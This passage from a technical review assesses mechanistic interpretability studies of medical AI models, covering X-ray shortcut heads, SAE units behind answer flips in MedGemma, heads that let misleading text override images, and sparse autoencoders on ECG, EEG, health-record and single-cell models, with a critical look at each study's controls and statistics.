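Training on X-rays did not remove the preference. After the researchers fine-tuned all 12 layers on 200 images, 121 of the 123 spurious images were still spurious, and the overall rate rose from 61.5% to 62.5%. They suggest that fine-tuning may entrench the shortcut, but the increase is only two images, and the average ratio fell from 35.6 to 29.2. In another run, they updated only the last two layers. This could not have changed the attention in layer 8, which comes earlier, so that run did not test whether the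 preference persists through training.

### Why removing the head had no specific effect

If a classifier uses the text through L8H10, removing that head should change more diagnoses in the spurious images than in the others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi tested this in two ViTs already fine-tuned on chest X-rays, one to choose among five labels and one to detect pneumonia.

| Classifier | Heads removed | Diagnoses changed, spurious images | Diagnoses changed, other images | p |
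|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five labels | L8H10 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| Five labels | L8H10, L7H2, L9H3 | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |
| Pneumonia | L8H10 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.435 |

They infer that the network stores the shortcut redundantly, so other components still carry it when these heads are removed. On this view, the shortcut is dangerous because tests of the model's output cannot reveal it.

Redundancy can hide a component's role. Suppose text in the corner of an image raises the pneumonia score by max(a, b), where a and b are the outputs of two heads, and both are 1 when there is text and 0 when there is none. Removing either head alone leaves the effect at 1, while removing both reduces it to 0.

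But the results are equally consistent with a head that plays no part in the diagnosis. L8H10 already favoured corners in a network that had not been trained to diagnose, so it did not acquire the preference as a diagnostic shortcut. Inpainting showed what changes the head's attention, but it did not show what changes the model's output. The preference's persistence after fine-tuning also fits this explanation, because training would do little to change a head that does not affect the output.

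Removing three heads is also inconclusive. Muhumuza and Kalenzi included L7H2 and L9H3 because each head's attention was concentrated on relatively few patches, not because the heads attended to the corner. Neither head put more than about 9% of its attention on any one patch. The paper also attributes the redundancy to superposition, but a network can have superposition without having spare copies of its features.

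The test could also have missed a modest effect. The percentages in the table's first row come from six changed diagnoses among 123 spurious images and four among 77 others. The 95% interval for the difference extends about 6 percentage points in either direction.

The corner patch might be an attention sink with a small value vector, in which case removing L8H10 would do almost nothing. Measuring the value vector would quickly test this.

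*Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (2024) introduced HIPPO, a method that adds or removes tissue in a pathology slide and measures how the model's prediction changes. Tests with HIPPO showed that, in models that detect the spread of breast cancer, attention maps often highlighted regions with no direct influence on the prediction.

### An experiment that would decide

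The paper reports how inpainting affected attention but not how it affected the diagnosis. Researchers could measure this by erasing the text from a fine-tuned classifier's input and checking whether the diagnosis changes. If the diagnosis stays the same, the classifier has no text shortcut for these images, and so no shortcut to store redundantly.

If it does change, activation patching can show whether L8H10 carries the effect. Researchers would run the classifier on the image without text, but replace L8H10's output with its output on the image with text.

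| Test | Text used, L8H10 is one of several carriers | Text used, but not through L8H10 | Text not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the text | Diagnosis score changes | Diagnosis score changes | No change |
| Remove L8H10 | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Copy L8H10's output into the run without text | Score moves towards the result with text | No change | No change |

Muhumuza and Kalenzi ran only the test in the middle row, which gives the same result in all three cases. In the example with two heads, copying head a alone into the run without text would raise the score by 1, although removing it alone does nothing. Copying could still fail if the carriers work only in combination, so researchers should also try it with groups of heads. Copying random heads would show how much the score moves by chance.

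A positive control would make the result easier to trust. Researchers could train a classifier on X-rays in which a stamp in the corner predicts the disease, confirm that it relies on the stamp, and check whether the search finds the heads responsible. If the search misses the heads behind a planted shortcut, a negative result on a hospital's model is weak evidence that the model has no such heads.

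### Joint removal and adversarial images in pathology

Removing components together can also reveal redundancy. If two groups of units back each other up, removing both should have a larger effect than the sum of removing each alone. Zafeiriou and colleagues report that removing the units for cribriform glands alone cut a prostate cancer grading network's pattern 4 predictions by 32%, and removing those for poorly formed glands alone cut them by 33%. Removing both cut them by 49%, less than the sum of 65%.

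There is no sign that either group compensates for the loss of the other, but the two share seven units, which complicates the comparison. Zafeiriou and colleagues think that unnamed units carry the rest of the evidence for pattern 4. This explanation also relies on information being stored elsewhere, but it has better support here because removing the named units had a far larger effect than removing random ones.

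Patra and colleagues (2026) applied activation patching to pathology in *Mechanistic interventions for explainable digital pathology uncovers adversarial vulnerabilities*, a paper for the computer vision conference ECCV. According to Zafeiriou and colleagues, Patra's team combined patching with SAEs to identify mechanisms associated with adversarial vulnerability, a model's tendency to make errors on deliberately altered images.

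Adversarial images suit activation patching because the clean and corrupted inputs can be nearly identical, and researchers don't have to remove a tumour and fill in the missing tissue to create them. However, a mechanism found this way explains how an attack succeeds, and the model may recognise tumours in ordinary slides through a different mechanism.

### A unit that responds to formal questions

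Models that answer questions about X-rays sometimes change their answer when a user rewords the question. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) measured this with 26,850 questions and 92,856 rewordings that another AI model had judged equivalent. Depending on the model and dataset, 3–37% of rewordings flipped the answer.

A model may have a low flip rate partly because it ignores the image. On questions about whether a finding was present, MedGemma 27B flipped its answer half as often as the smaller MedGemma 4B. But it also gave the same answer 85% of the time when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a blank image, compared with 66% for the smaller model.

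To explain the flips in MedGemma 4B, Sadanandan and Behzadan used an SAE that Google built for Gemma, the general language model MedGemma is based on. They did not retrain it. They selected 158 clear flips and compared the SAE's units at the last token between the two wordings.

Unit 3818 in layer 17 was consistently among the units that changed most. Its activation was about 280–390 for formal questions and below 50 for most casual ones. The word "evidence" does not explain the difference, since the activation was 342 for "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" but 68 for "Any evidence of X here?" The researchers propose that the unit makes the model more cautious, so a formal question is more likely to get a "no".

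They tested this by removing the change in the unit's activation from the run with the reworded question:

x_patched = x_reworded − Δf · D₃₈₁₈

Here x is the activation in layer 17, Δf is the difference in unit 3818's activation between the two wordings, and D₃₈₁₈ is that unit's atom. On average, the intervention restored 45% of the original gap between the scores for "yes" and "no". It fully reversed 23 of the 158 flips (15%).

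In 158 pairs whose answers had not flipped, the same procedure moved the gap by only 0.03, compared with 1.31 in the pairs that flipped. This control is weaker than it looks because the size of the intervention depends on Δf, the difference in the unit's activation between the wordings. If Δf was small in the unflipped pairs, there was little to remove. A better control would use unflipped pairs with a Δf as large as in the flipped ones.

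The proposed explanation does not cover every case. In one of the paper's five examples, the model answered "no" to the casually worded question about a collapsed part of the lung and "yes" to the formal version.

The researchers then set the unit to zero for every question. They also rewrote each question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?", which requires no access to the model's activations.

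| Change to MedGemma 4B | Questions with a flip | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Unit 3818 set to zero | 10.8% | 76.9% |
| Control unit with similar activation set to zero | 15.4% | 78.1% |
| Questions rewritten | 12.4% | 77.6% |
| Unit 3818 set to zero and questions rewritten | 9.2% | 76.1% |

The control unit had almost no effect, and zeroing five other units that predicted flips lowered the rate only to 14.1%. On PadChest, a Spanish dataset, zeroing unit 3818 lowered the rate from 42.4% to 33.8%. The unit clearly affects the answers, and the evidence is stronger than for the X-ray head.

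The practical benefit is less certain. The experiment in the table used 4,407 questions from MIMIC-CXR, but only 3,266 remain in the filtered benchmark, so the experiment probably included rewordings that were not equivalent. Setting the unit to zero helped most with rewordings related to negation, and the filter rejected 93% of rewordings with negation patterns.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also did not measure how the intervention changed the balance between missed findings and false alarms. If their explanation is right, the intervention should make the model answer "yes" more often. Rewriting the questions should be the better remedy, because a deterministic model must give the same answer to two wordings that are rewritten as the same sentence. The answers that still flipped after rewriting suggest that the rules missed many questions or extracted different findings from the two wordings.

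### Heads that let text override an image

*CRAFT* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies two other errors in models that answer questions about medical images. In one, the model follows a misleading sentence in the prompt instead of what the image shows. In the other, the model gives a definite answer even though the relevant part of the image is missing.

For misleading text, they measured the model's preference for the wrong answer as

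δ = log p(wrong answer) − log p(right answer)

and searched for the heads responsible in three steps:

1. Run the model on the same image and question with a misleading sentence and with a harmless one.
2. Copy each layer's activations near the answer from the harmless run into the misleading run, and find the layers where this brings δ closest to its normal value.
3. Within those layers, switch off one head at a time. Keep the heads whose removal lowers δ a lot but hardly affects accuracy on ordinary questions.

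For the other error, they blacked out the relevant region and looked for heads whose removal made the model more likely to answer "unknown". They selected heads on 70% of the examples and tested them on the rest. The table compares removing the selected heads with removing the same number of randomly chosen heads. The first four rows use VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, and the last two use SLAKE, a similar set.

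| Measure and model | No heads removed | Random heads removed | Selected heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows misleading text before the question, Hulu-Med 4B | 44.6% | 40.8% | 14.4% |
| Follows misleading text before the question, InternVL3.5 4B | 21.7% | 24.0% | 7.4% |
| Follows misleading text before the answer, Hulu-Med 4B | 98.2% | 98.7% | 70.3% |
| Follows misleading text before the answer, InternVL3.5 4B | 60.6% | 77.7% | 19.4% |
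| Answers "unknown" when the region is missing, Hulu-Med 4B | 37.9% | 45.5% | 65.2% |
| Answers "unknown" when the region is missing, InternVL3.5 4B | 22.6% | 16.1% | 32.3% |

In Hulu-Med 4B, removing six of the 1,152 heads was enough to cause the large drop in the first row. This is the strongest evidence so far that a few components of a medical model contribute to a particular error. It also shows that removing a few heads can have a large, specific effect in a transformer of this size, so redundancy should not be the default explanation when an ablation has no effect.

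The control is weaker for InternVL3.5. Zhu and colleagues chose ten heads only because removing them did little harm to ordinary answers. Removing these heads lowered the rate for text before the question to 7.4%, the same as removing heads chosen with misleading text in mind, but it turned more correct answers into wrong ones.

The results for missing evidence are less convincing. The percentages for InternVL3.5 are consistent with a test set of 31 images, which would make the gain three more "unknown" answers. For Hulu-Med 4B, removing the heads also lowered accuracy on intact images from 100% to 90.7%. The paper gives two figures for accuracy after removing random heads in what appears to be the same setting, 88.4% and 96.9%, so it is unclear whether removing the selected heads reduces accuracy less than removing random ones.

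In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues added noise to the relevant region instead of blacking it out. Removing the same six heads raised the share of "unknown" answers by 32–34 points whether the noise was weak or strong. A mechanism that judges the quality of the evidence should probably have responded differently to the two noise levels. The result looks more like a general shift towards "unknown", although the smaller loss on intact images suggests that the shift varies between images.

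Zhu and colleagues conclude that separate heads cause the errors involving misleading text and missing evidence, partly because the sets of heads selected for each error did not overlap. For Hulu-Med 4B on SLAKE, the lack of overlap is weak evidence because the sets contained only ten and six heads, and two random sets of those sizes would share 0.05 heads on average. The layers are better evidence, since the heads for misleading text were mostly in layers 12–22 and those for missing evidence mostly in layers 31–35. Removing each set and measuring the other error would test the separation directly.

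### Which tools carried over from language models

The tools worked best in the parts of medical models that are language models. An SAE built for Gemma could be used on MedGemma without retraining, and the unit it revealed responds to the wording of the question. CRAFT also worked without images. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, removing selected heads from the language model Qwen3-4B cut the rate of following misleading text from 53.7% to 3.7% in the best case. Removing random heads cut it only to 46.3%.

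The choice of heads also partly transferred between models. Removing the heads in Hulu-Med at the positions selected in InternVL3.5 made Hulu-Med follow misleading text on VQA-RAD 18 points less often. Head numbering is arbitrary, so this should work only if both models were developed from the same earlier model. Both have 36 layers with 32 heads each, which is consistent with a shared origin. The mechanism may therefore have come from a general language model rather than from medical training.

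Interventions are harder in image encoders. Computing a ViT's attention patterns is easy, and Muhumuza and Kalenzi needed almost no changes to do it. Linking a pattern to a diagnosis is difficult because it requires a suitable corrupted image and a classifier whose output depends on the difference between that image and the original.

None of these experiments shows that a medical circuit meets the faithfulness standard used for circuits in language models. Unit 3818 accounts for less than half of the change in the model's preference. Zhu and colleagues say they verified sufficiency as well as necessity, but they did so with probes and a tuned lens, which translates each layer's activations into a provisional answer. These methods show when the model's preference changes, not whether the selected heads are enough to change it.

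CRAFT's setup would allow a direct test. Researchers could run the model with the harmless sentence, replace the selected heads' outputs with those from the misleading run, and check whether the model switches to the wrong answer.

For an image encoder, researchers could adapt Vi-CD, which has found small circuits sufficient for recognizing everyday objects. They would need pairs of X-rays with and without a finding such as a lung nodule. They could make these pairs by inpainting the nodule and have a radiologist check them. If the resulting circuit still detected nodules in X-rays from another hospital, and stayed inactive on X-rays of healthy lungs with text in the corner, that would be good evidence of a medical mechanism.

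## Models of heart signals, brain signals, patient records and cells

Instead of images, some medical models take heart traces, brain recordings, patient records or the gene activity of single cells as input. A few of these inputs are more like text than like a scan.

### How the data become tokens

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through several channels called leads. CSFM, an ECG model, cuts each of 12 leads into pieces of 100 milliseconds, giving 1,200 tokens for a ten-second recording. Models of the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, often use pieces of about one second. As in a ViT, each piece is a list of measurements that has no entry in a vocabulary. Health-record models instead turn each event, such as a drug, a diagnosis or a blood test result in the top fifth of its range, into a token from a fixed list.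 Cell models treat each gene as a token. Geneformer orders a cell's genes by how active they are relative to their usual level, while scGPT combines each gene's identity with a number for its activity.

Health records are the closest to text, because their tokens come from a vocabulary and are ordered in time, and a model can train by predicting the next one. Genes also form a vocabulary but have no natural order. Both are useful intermediate cases because they combine medical or biological content with a text-like format. Researchers can list the tokens that activate an SAE unit, or delete one drug from a record without inpainting. If a language-model finding holds for records but fails for scans, the image format is a more likely reason than the medical content.

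### Cardiac concepts in single units

*CADENCE* (Duan, Naik and colleagues, 2026) trained an SAE with 8,192 units on the last layer of CSFM, using about nine million tokens from 150,000 ECGs. It scored each unit on a recording by the unit's highest activation on any token. Averaged over 16 diagnoses, the best single unit had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the best of CSFM's 768 original dimensions.

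Some units respond to features that are easy to recognise on the ECG trace. One was active on a single early, wide heartbeat and inactive on the normal beats around it. Another, for slow heart rhythms, was active on the long flat stretches between beats. A language model described 1,000 units and predicted their activations on other ECGs with a median rank correlation of 0.65. However, these units came from the 2,991 that had passed a filter, which excluded, among others, units without a clear lead, because nearly all the descriptions that failed in a pilot were of such units.

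Classifiers using all SAE units also did slightly better than classifiers using the original vectors (0.946 versus 0.929). But Duan and colleagues took the maximum over tokens for the SAE units and the mean for the original vectors. One abnormal beat in ten seconds barely changes a mean, though it can determine a maximum. The results for individual diagnoses fit this explanation:

| Diagnosis | Where it usually shows | AUC, original vectors | AUC, SAE units |
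|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | Throughout the recording | 0.973 | 0.974 |
| Slow sinus rhythm | Throughout the recording | 0.990 | 0.991 |
| Premature ventricular beats | Single beats | 0.915 | 0.946 |
| Inferior infarct | Certain leads | 0.896 | 0.943 |
| Anterior infarct | Certain leads | 0.877 | 0.919 |

The team also found that removing single units lowered a linear classifier's score, while removing control units had no effect. This result follows from how they chose the units. As with the probes on DINOv2, a linear classifier's score is a sum of each unit's contribution. The team picked the unit with the largest contribution, so removing it had to lower the score. They picked one of the controls because it was orthogonal to the classifier's weights, so removing it could not change the score. The experiment therefore describes the classifier they added rather than a computation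 inside CSFM.

### Six ECG models compared

In *ECG-InterpBench*, Duan and Qiu (2026) compared six ECG models, using the same SAE sizes for each. Five layers, five dictionary sizes and three seeds per model gave 450 SAEs. For each of 49 ECG measurements, such as heart rate, they chose the unit that followed the measurement best in the training data and calculated the correlation between the two on new patients. Coverage is the share of measurements for which this correlation was at least 0.20. The table shows averages over layers, sizes and seeds, with 95% intervals in brackets.

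| Model | Variance reconstructed | Single-unit correlation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG-JEPA | 0.972 (0.972–0.972) | 0.351 (0.343–0.359) | 0.772 (0.761–0.794) |
| ECG-FM | 0.940 (0.939–0.940) | 0.331 (0.322–0.340) | 0.788 (0.753–0.806) |
| CARDIAC-FM | 0.936 (0.936–0.937) | 0.331 (0.322–0.339) | 0.806 (0.772–0.821) |
| ST-MEM | 0.916 (0.915–0.917) | 0.314 (0.304–0.325) | 0.726 (0.690–0.750) |
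| HuBERT-ECG | 0.985 (0.985–0.985) | 0.272 (0.258–0.285) | 0.663 (0.620–0.702) |
| CSFM | 0.964 (0.963–0.965) | 0.266 (0.255–0.277) | 0.659 (0.613–0.682) |

HuBERT-ECG was the easiest model to reconstruct but had some of the least informative units, so reconstruction is a poor guide to interpretability here too. Duan and Qiu repeated the comparison on 100,000 ECGs from another dataset, with only seven measurements. HuBERT-ECG again scored highest on reconstruction and ECG-JEPA on single-unit correlation, but this time ECG-JEPA, not CARDIAC-FM, scored highest on coverage.

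As a control, the benchmark includes SAEs with random directions. At one dictionary size, trained units had higher average correlations than random ones in every model (0.265–0.342 versus 0.190–0.290 across models). But random directions in ECG-JEPA (0.290) had a higher average correlation than trained units in HuBERT-ECG and CSFM. The ranking of models therefore partly reflects how easy each model's activations are to read in any direction.

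In the same test, the best original dimension followed the measurements better than the best SAE unit did in all six models (0.301 versus 0.266 for CSFM). CADENCE had reported the opposite for CSFM, also using 49 measurements from the public dataset PTB-XL. ECG-InterpBench seems to apply its SAEs to one vector per recording, which would remove the advantage of taking a maximum over tokens. Whether SAE units beat neurons for ECGs is unsettled until someone repeats both analyses with the same pooling.

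Duan and Qiu did not test whether models that diagnose better also have more interpretable units, and they warn against treating their rankings as rankings of diagnostic performance. The closest available figure is how well a linear readout of all 768 dimensions predicts the measurements. Across the six models, its correlation with the single-unit score is about 0.85 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.98). This seems to differ from the image models, where capability and interpretability showed no clear link. However, both ECG scores use the same measurements, and a model that holds little information about heart rate cannot have a good heart-rate unit.

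Duan and Qiu did find one advantage to SAE units. Editing five of them to change one predicted measurement changed unrelated measurements less than editing five original dimensions did. This held in all five models with enough data, but only 5–15 of the 49 measurements qualified in each model. Even with SAE units, the unwanted change was typically 0.7–1.1 times the size of the intended one.

### Brain signals and entangled concepts

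Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SleepFM, REVE and LaBraM, which they had fine-tuned to separate normal from abnormal EEG recordings. The data came from 3,036 people. When they replaced a layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, the AUC fell by at most 0.017, so the autoencoders kept nearly all the information needed for this task.

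They then tested whether they could remove one concept without damaging another. To remove abnormality, for example, they ranked the units by how closely their atoms aligned with a direction for abnormality, and set more and more of them to their average value in normal recordings. Fixed probes measured how much information about each concept remained:

selectivity = (A_other − A_target) − (the same difference when units are chosen at random)

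A is a probe's AUC averaged over all sizes of intervention. If A is 0.85 for age and 0.60 for abnormality, the difference is 0.25. If A is 0.80 for age and 0.75 for abnormality with random units, that difference is 0.05, so the selectivity is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20.

Whether the researchers could remove a concept selectively depended on the model and layer. They could do so for abnormality and age in the later layers of SleepFM, and for anti-seizure medication in the last layer of LaBraM. In REVE, probes could easily detect abnormality, but removing it was no more selective than changing random units. The researchers call the worst cases, including age in LaBraM's fourth layer, "wrecking-ball" interventions because removing one concept also removed the other.

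This entanglement of age and abnormality can be legitimate. The dataset includes both children and adults, and slow waves that are normal in a young child can be a sign of disease in an awake adult, so a good model should use age to judge abnormality. Testing within narrow age groups would help to distinguish this legitimate link from a bias.

The team also translated edited activations back into frequencies. Changing 164 of SleepFM's 1,024 units in one abnormal recording reduced its slow waves and restored its alpha rhythm, until it matched normal recordings. Moving units towards their normal averages should have roughly this effect by design, so changing the same number of randomly chosen units would have been a useful comparison. The translation also loses the timing of the waves and cannot reproduce their shapes, which is a serious limitation because 76% of the abnormal recordings contained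 epileptic discharges, which specialists recognise largely by shape.

### Do health-record models have their own disease categories?

*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, trained SAEs on a transformer for the MIMIC-IV hospital records. It used a language model to interpret the SAE units and concluded that the transformer had learned a system of clinical categories distinct from the standard ICD disease codes. The units were organised by how common they were, and some seemed to match whole syndromes.

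The units' activity agreed with held-out ICD-based disease labels, and activation patching showed that changing some units affected others in later layers. These checks support the units' clinical meaning more than the claim about a separate ontology. The two findings are compatible, since a unit could follow diabetes codes while also responding to insulin and blood sugar tests. But if the categories come from the transformer rather than from one SAE's dictionary, they should reappear in SAEs with other sizes and seeds.

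Another study suggests that many SAE units would not recur if training were repeated with a different random seed. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, trained SAEs on FlatASCEND, a health-record model with only 14.5 million parameters. Across three seeds, 21% of units recurred at layer 6, compared with 42% at the input layer. Input units may recur more often because they mostly detect individual tokens. In the outpatient data, 46% of them responded to a single token, whereas layer-6 units responded to about 30 tokens on average. One layer-6 unit, from hospital data, combined three classes of drugs used to sedate patients on ventilators.

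Sainsbury and colleagues also used the SAE units to predict death. The table gives AUCs for classifiers using these units, the model's original vectors, or token counts.

| Data and period observed | SAE units | Original vectors | Token counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| eICU, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| INSPECT outpatients, first year | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |
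| MIMIC-IV, whole record | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |

SAE units did best only when the classifier had the whole record, which includes events shortly before death, such as orders for comfort care. With a fair cut-off, they always did worse than the original vectors, and in two of the three datasets they also did worse than token counts. So a text-like format did not prevent the loss in performance that researchers have seen with SAEs elsewhere.

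Sainsbury and colleagues then tested whether particular units affect what the model generates. Warfarin, a blood thinner, raises a clotting measure called INR. They removed units for high INR and checked whether the model still predicted a rise after warfarin. To avoid adding the SAE's reconstruction errors, they changed the activation h only by the effect of the edit:

h′ = h + decode(edited z) − decode(z)

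This reduced the noise about 86-fold. Even so, none of the four experiments had an effect outside the range produced by random units. In the largest, removing INR units changed the warfarin effect by −0.140, while removing random sets changed it by between −0.14 and +0.02. With only 10–20 random sets per experiment, the test could have missed a real effect.

### Tracing circuits in models of cells

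In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained SAEs on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT. About 52% of Geneformer's units and 31% of scGPT's responded to groups of genes known to work together.

The same paper reports massive superposition because 99.8% of Geneformer's units did not match any of the 50 directions that best summarise the activations. But nearly orthogonal units cannot cluster around one direction, so 50 directions could match at most about 100 of the 4,608 units in a layer, or 2%, whatever the model stores. The claim that Geneformer fits 82,525 concepts into 1,152 dimensions also relies on a total across the dictionaries of 18 layers, and Kendiukhov chose the size of those dictionaries.

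A second paper, Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, measured how the units affect one another:

1. Run a cell through the model and record the SAE units in all later layers.
2. Set one unit in an earlier layer to zero and run the cell again.
3. Repeat for 200 cells. For each later unit, calculate d, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the change.
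4. Keep the link if |d| is above 0.5 and the change has the same sign in more than 70% of cells.

This produced 96,892 links across four combinations of model, cells and SAE training data. A large d means that an effect is consistent, not necessarily large. For example, a tiny change of −0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.001 has a d of −1.

Between 65.5% and 89.4% of the links were what Kendiukhov calls inhibitory, meaning that removing the first unit weakens the second. The name is confusing because the first unit supports the second in the intact model. The SAE's design could raise the share of inhibitory links. Exactly 32 units are active for each gene, so when one drops out, another replaces it. If the same units drop out from cell to cell but their replacements vary, the thresholds will keep the decreases and discard the increases.

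The two models agreed on broad patterns. Both linked the same 1,142 ordered pairs of biological processes, such as DNA damage response to DNA replication, compared with 107 expected by chance. They agreed much less on individual genes. For 33,301 pairs of genes linked in both models, the correlation between effects was only 0.10. The effects had the same sign in 66% of these pairs, but about 60% would match by chance because most links in both models are negative.

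### Gene regulation or co-expression

Two genes are co-expressed if they tend to be active in the same cells. One may regulate the other, or something else may control both. Kendiukhov compared the links with several kinds of biological evidence. The table shows results for Geneformer with SAEs trained on K562 cells, a leukaemia cell line.

| Test | Result | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Linked units share a known function, well-annotated starting units | 52.4% | 8.5% |
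| The same, random starting units | 21.5–26.3% | 8.5% |
| A linked regulator is known to bind near the gene | about 77% | 37.5% |
| Link predicts the direction of change when a gene is turned down, K562 cells | 52.08% | 52.06% |
| The same, RPE1 cells | 56.40% | 56.05% |

The links clearly reflect known biological functions, although choosing well-annotated units roughly doubled the match. The binding result is encouraging but needs a control for gene activity, because regulators may bind more often near highly active genes, which may also be more likely to appear in the links.

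The last two rows most directly test cause and effect, and the model did almost no better than chance. The chance level is above 50% because both predictions and outcomes are mostly negative. If 85% of predictions and 55% of outcomes are negative, they will agree 0.85 × 0.55 + 0.15 × 0.45 = 53.5% of the time by chance.

Kendiukhov reports a weak regulatory signal among pairs with binding evidence. Predictions for these pairs beat chance by 0.89 points in K562 cells and 1.03 points in RPE1 cells. With 3,545 and 5,009 pairs, the standard errors are at least about 0.8 and 0.7 points, so neither result is distinguishable from chance.

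The study of individual units found similar results. When researchers turned down one gene at a time, 92 of 100 changes affected at least one Geneformer unit. But the affected units matched the known targets of only 3 of 48 transcription factors (proteins that regulate other genes). Training the SAE on more varied tissues raised this to 5 of 48, but none of the original three were among them, which suggests the matches were due to chance.

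Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer itself is the bottleneck. The test may also have been too weak, because it used only 20 cells per gene and only 2.5 units responded on average. Running the same test on the raw gene measurements would show whether those 20 cells contain a detectable regulatory signal.

A third paper, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026), studied attention instead of SAE units. It found that attention between genes was less useful for predicting the effects of perturbations than simple properties of single genes (AUC of 0.70 versus 0.81–0.88). Removing heads that seemed to represent regulation did no harm. The three papers make it likely that these models mostly represent co-expression, meaning which genes are active together. The one result against this is that co-expression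 explains less than 1% of the variation in the strength of circuit links. But this concerns only links that had already passed the threshold, and a link can differ from co-expression without reflecting regulation.

Cell models may still be useful for practical corrections. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* reports units for both biological and technical signals in scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer. It also reports that using these units reduced unwanted technical effects while preserving the main biological signal.

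### The level of replication for each kind of data

SAEs can reconstruct the activations of all these models, but the evidence at the higher levels varies much more from model to model.

| Data | Same finding as in language models | Strongest control | Strongest intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG | Units follow diagnoses, but studies conflict on whether they beat neurons | SAEs with random directions | Edits with fewer side effects than edits to original dimensions |
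| EEG | Reconstructions preserve classification | Random units | Selective removal in some layers of two models |
| Health records | Later units combine many tokens, but few recur across seeds | Random units and token counts | Links between units in one model, no significant effect on generated records in another |
| Cells | Units match known groups of genes | Shuffled labels and chance agreement of signs | Consistent effects between units that barely predict real perturbations |

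ECG research has the best controls and cell research has the most extensive circuits, but neither has an intervention showing that the units explain the model's own predictions. None of the controls in the table is an untrained network. In medical imaging, comparisons with untrained networks showed that a good reconstruction proves little. This control would be especially informative for health records and cells. An untrained transformer still receives a separate vector for every drug or gene, so an SAE could find clear units for them even if the model had learned nothing.

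Few independent groups have contributed to this evidence. Duan and Qiu co-authored both ECG studies, and Kendiukhov alone wrote the three cell papers discussed in detail. CADENCE, FlatASCEND and the ICML study use data from the Boston hospital that supplied the X-rays for SAE-Rad and MAIRA-2, so agreement among these studies could partly reflect that hospital's patients and practices.

The labels are also uncertain. Many of CADENCE's labels come from the ECG machine's automatic reading, though its units also did well on cardiologists' diagnoses in PTB-XL. ICD codes are used for billing as well as medicine, and lists of a transcription factor's targets are incomplete. When a unit's activation doesn't match such a label, the activation could be wrong, or it could reflect something missing from the label. To tell which, an expert would need to review these cases without knowing the unit's activation.
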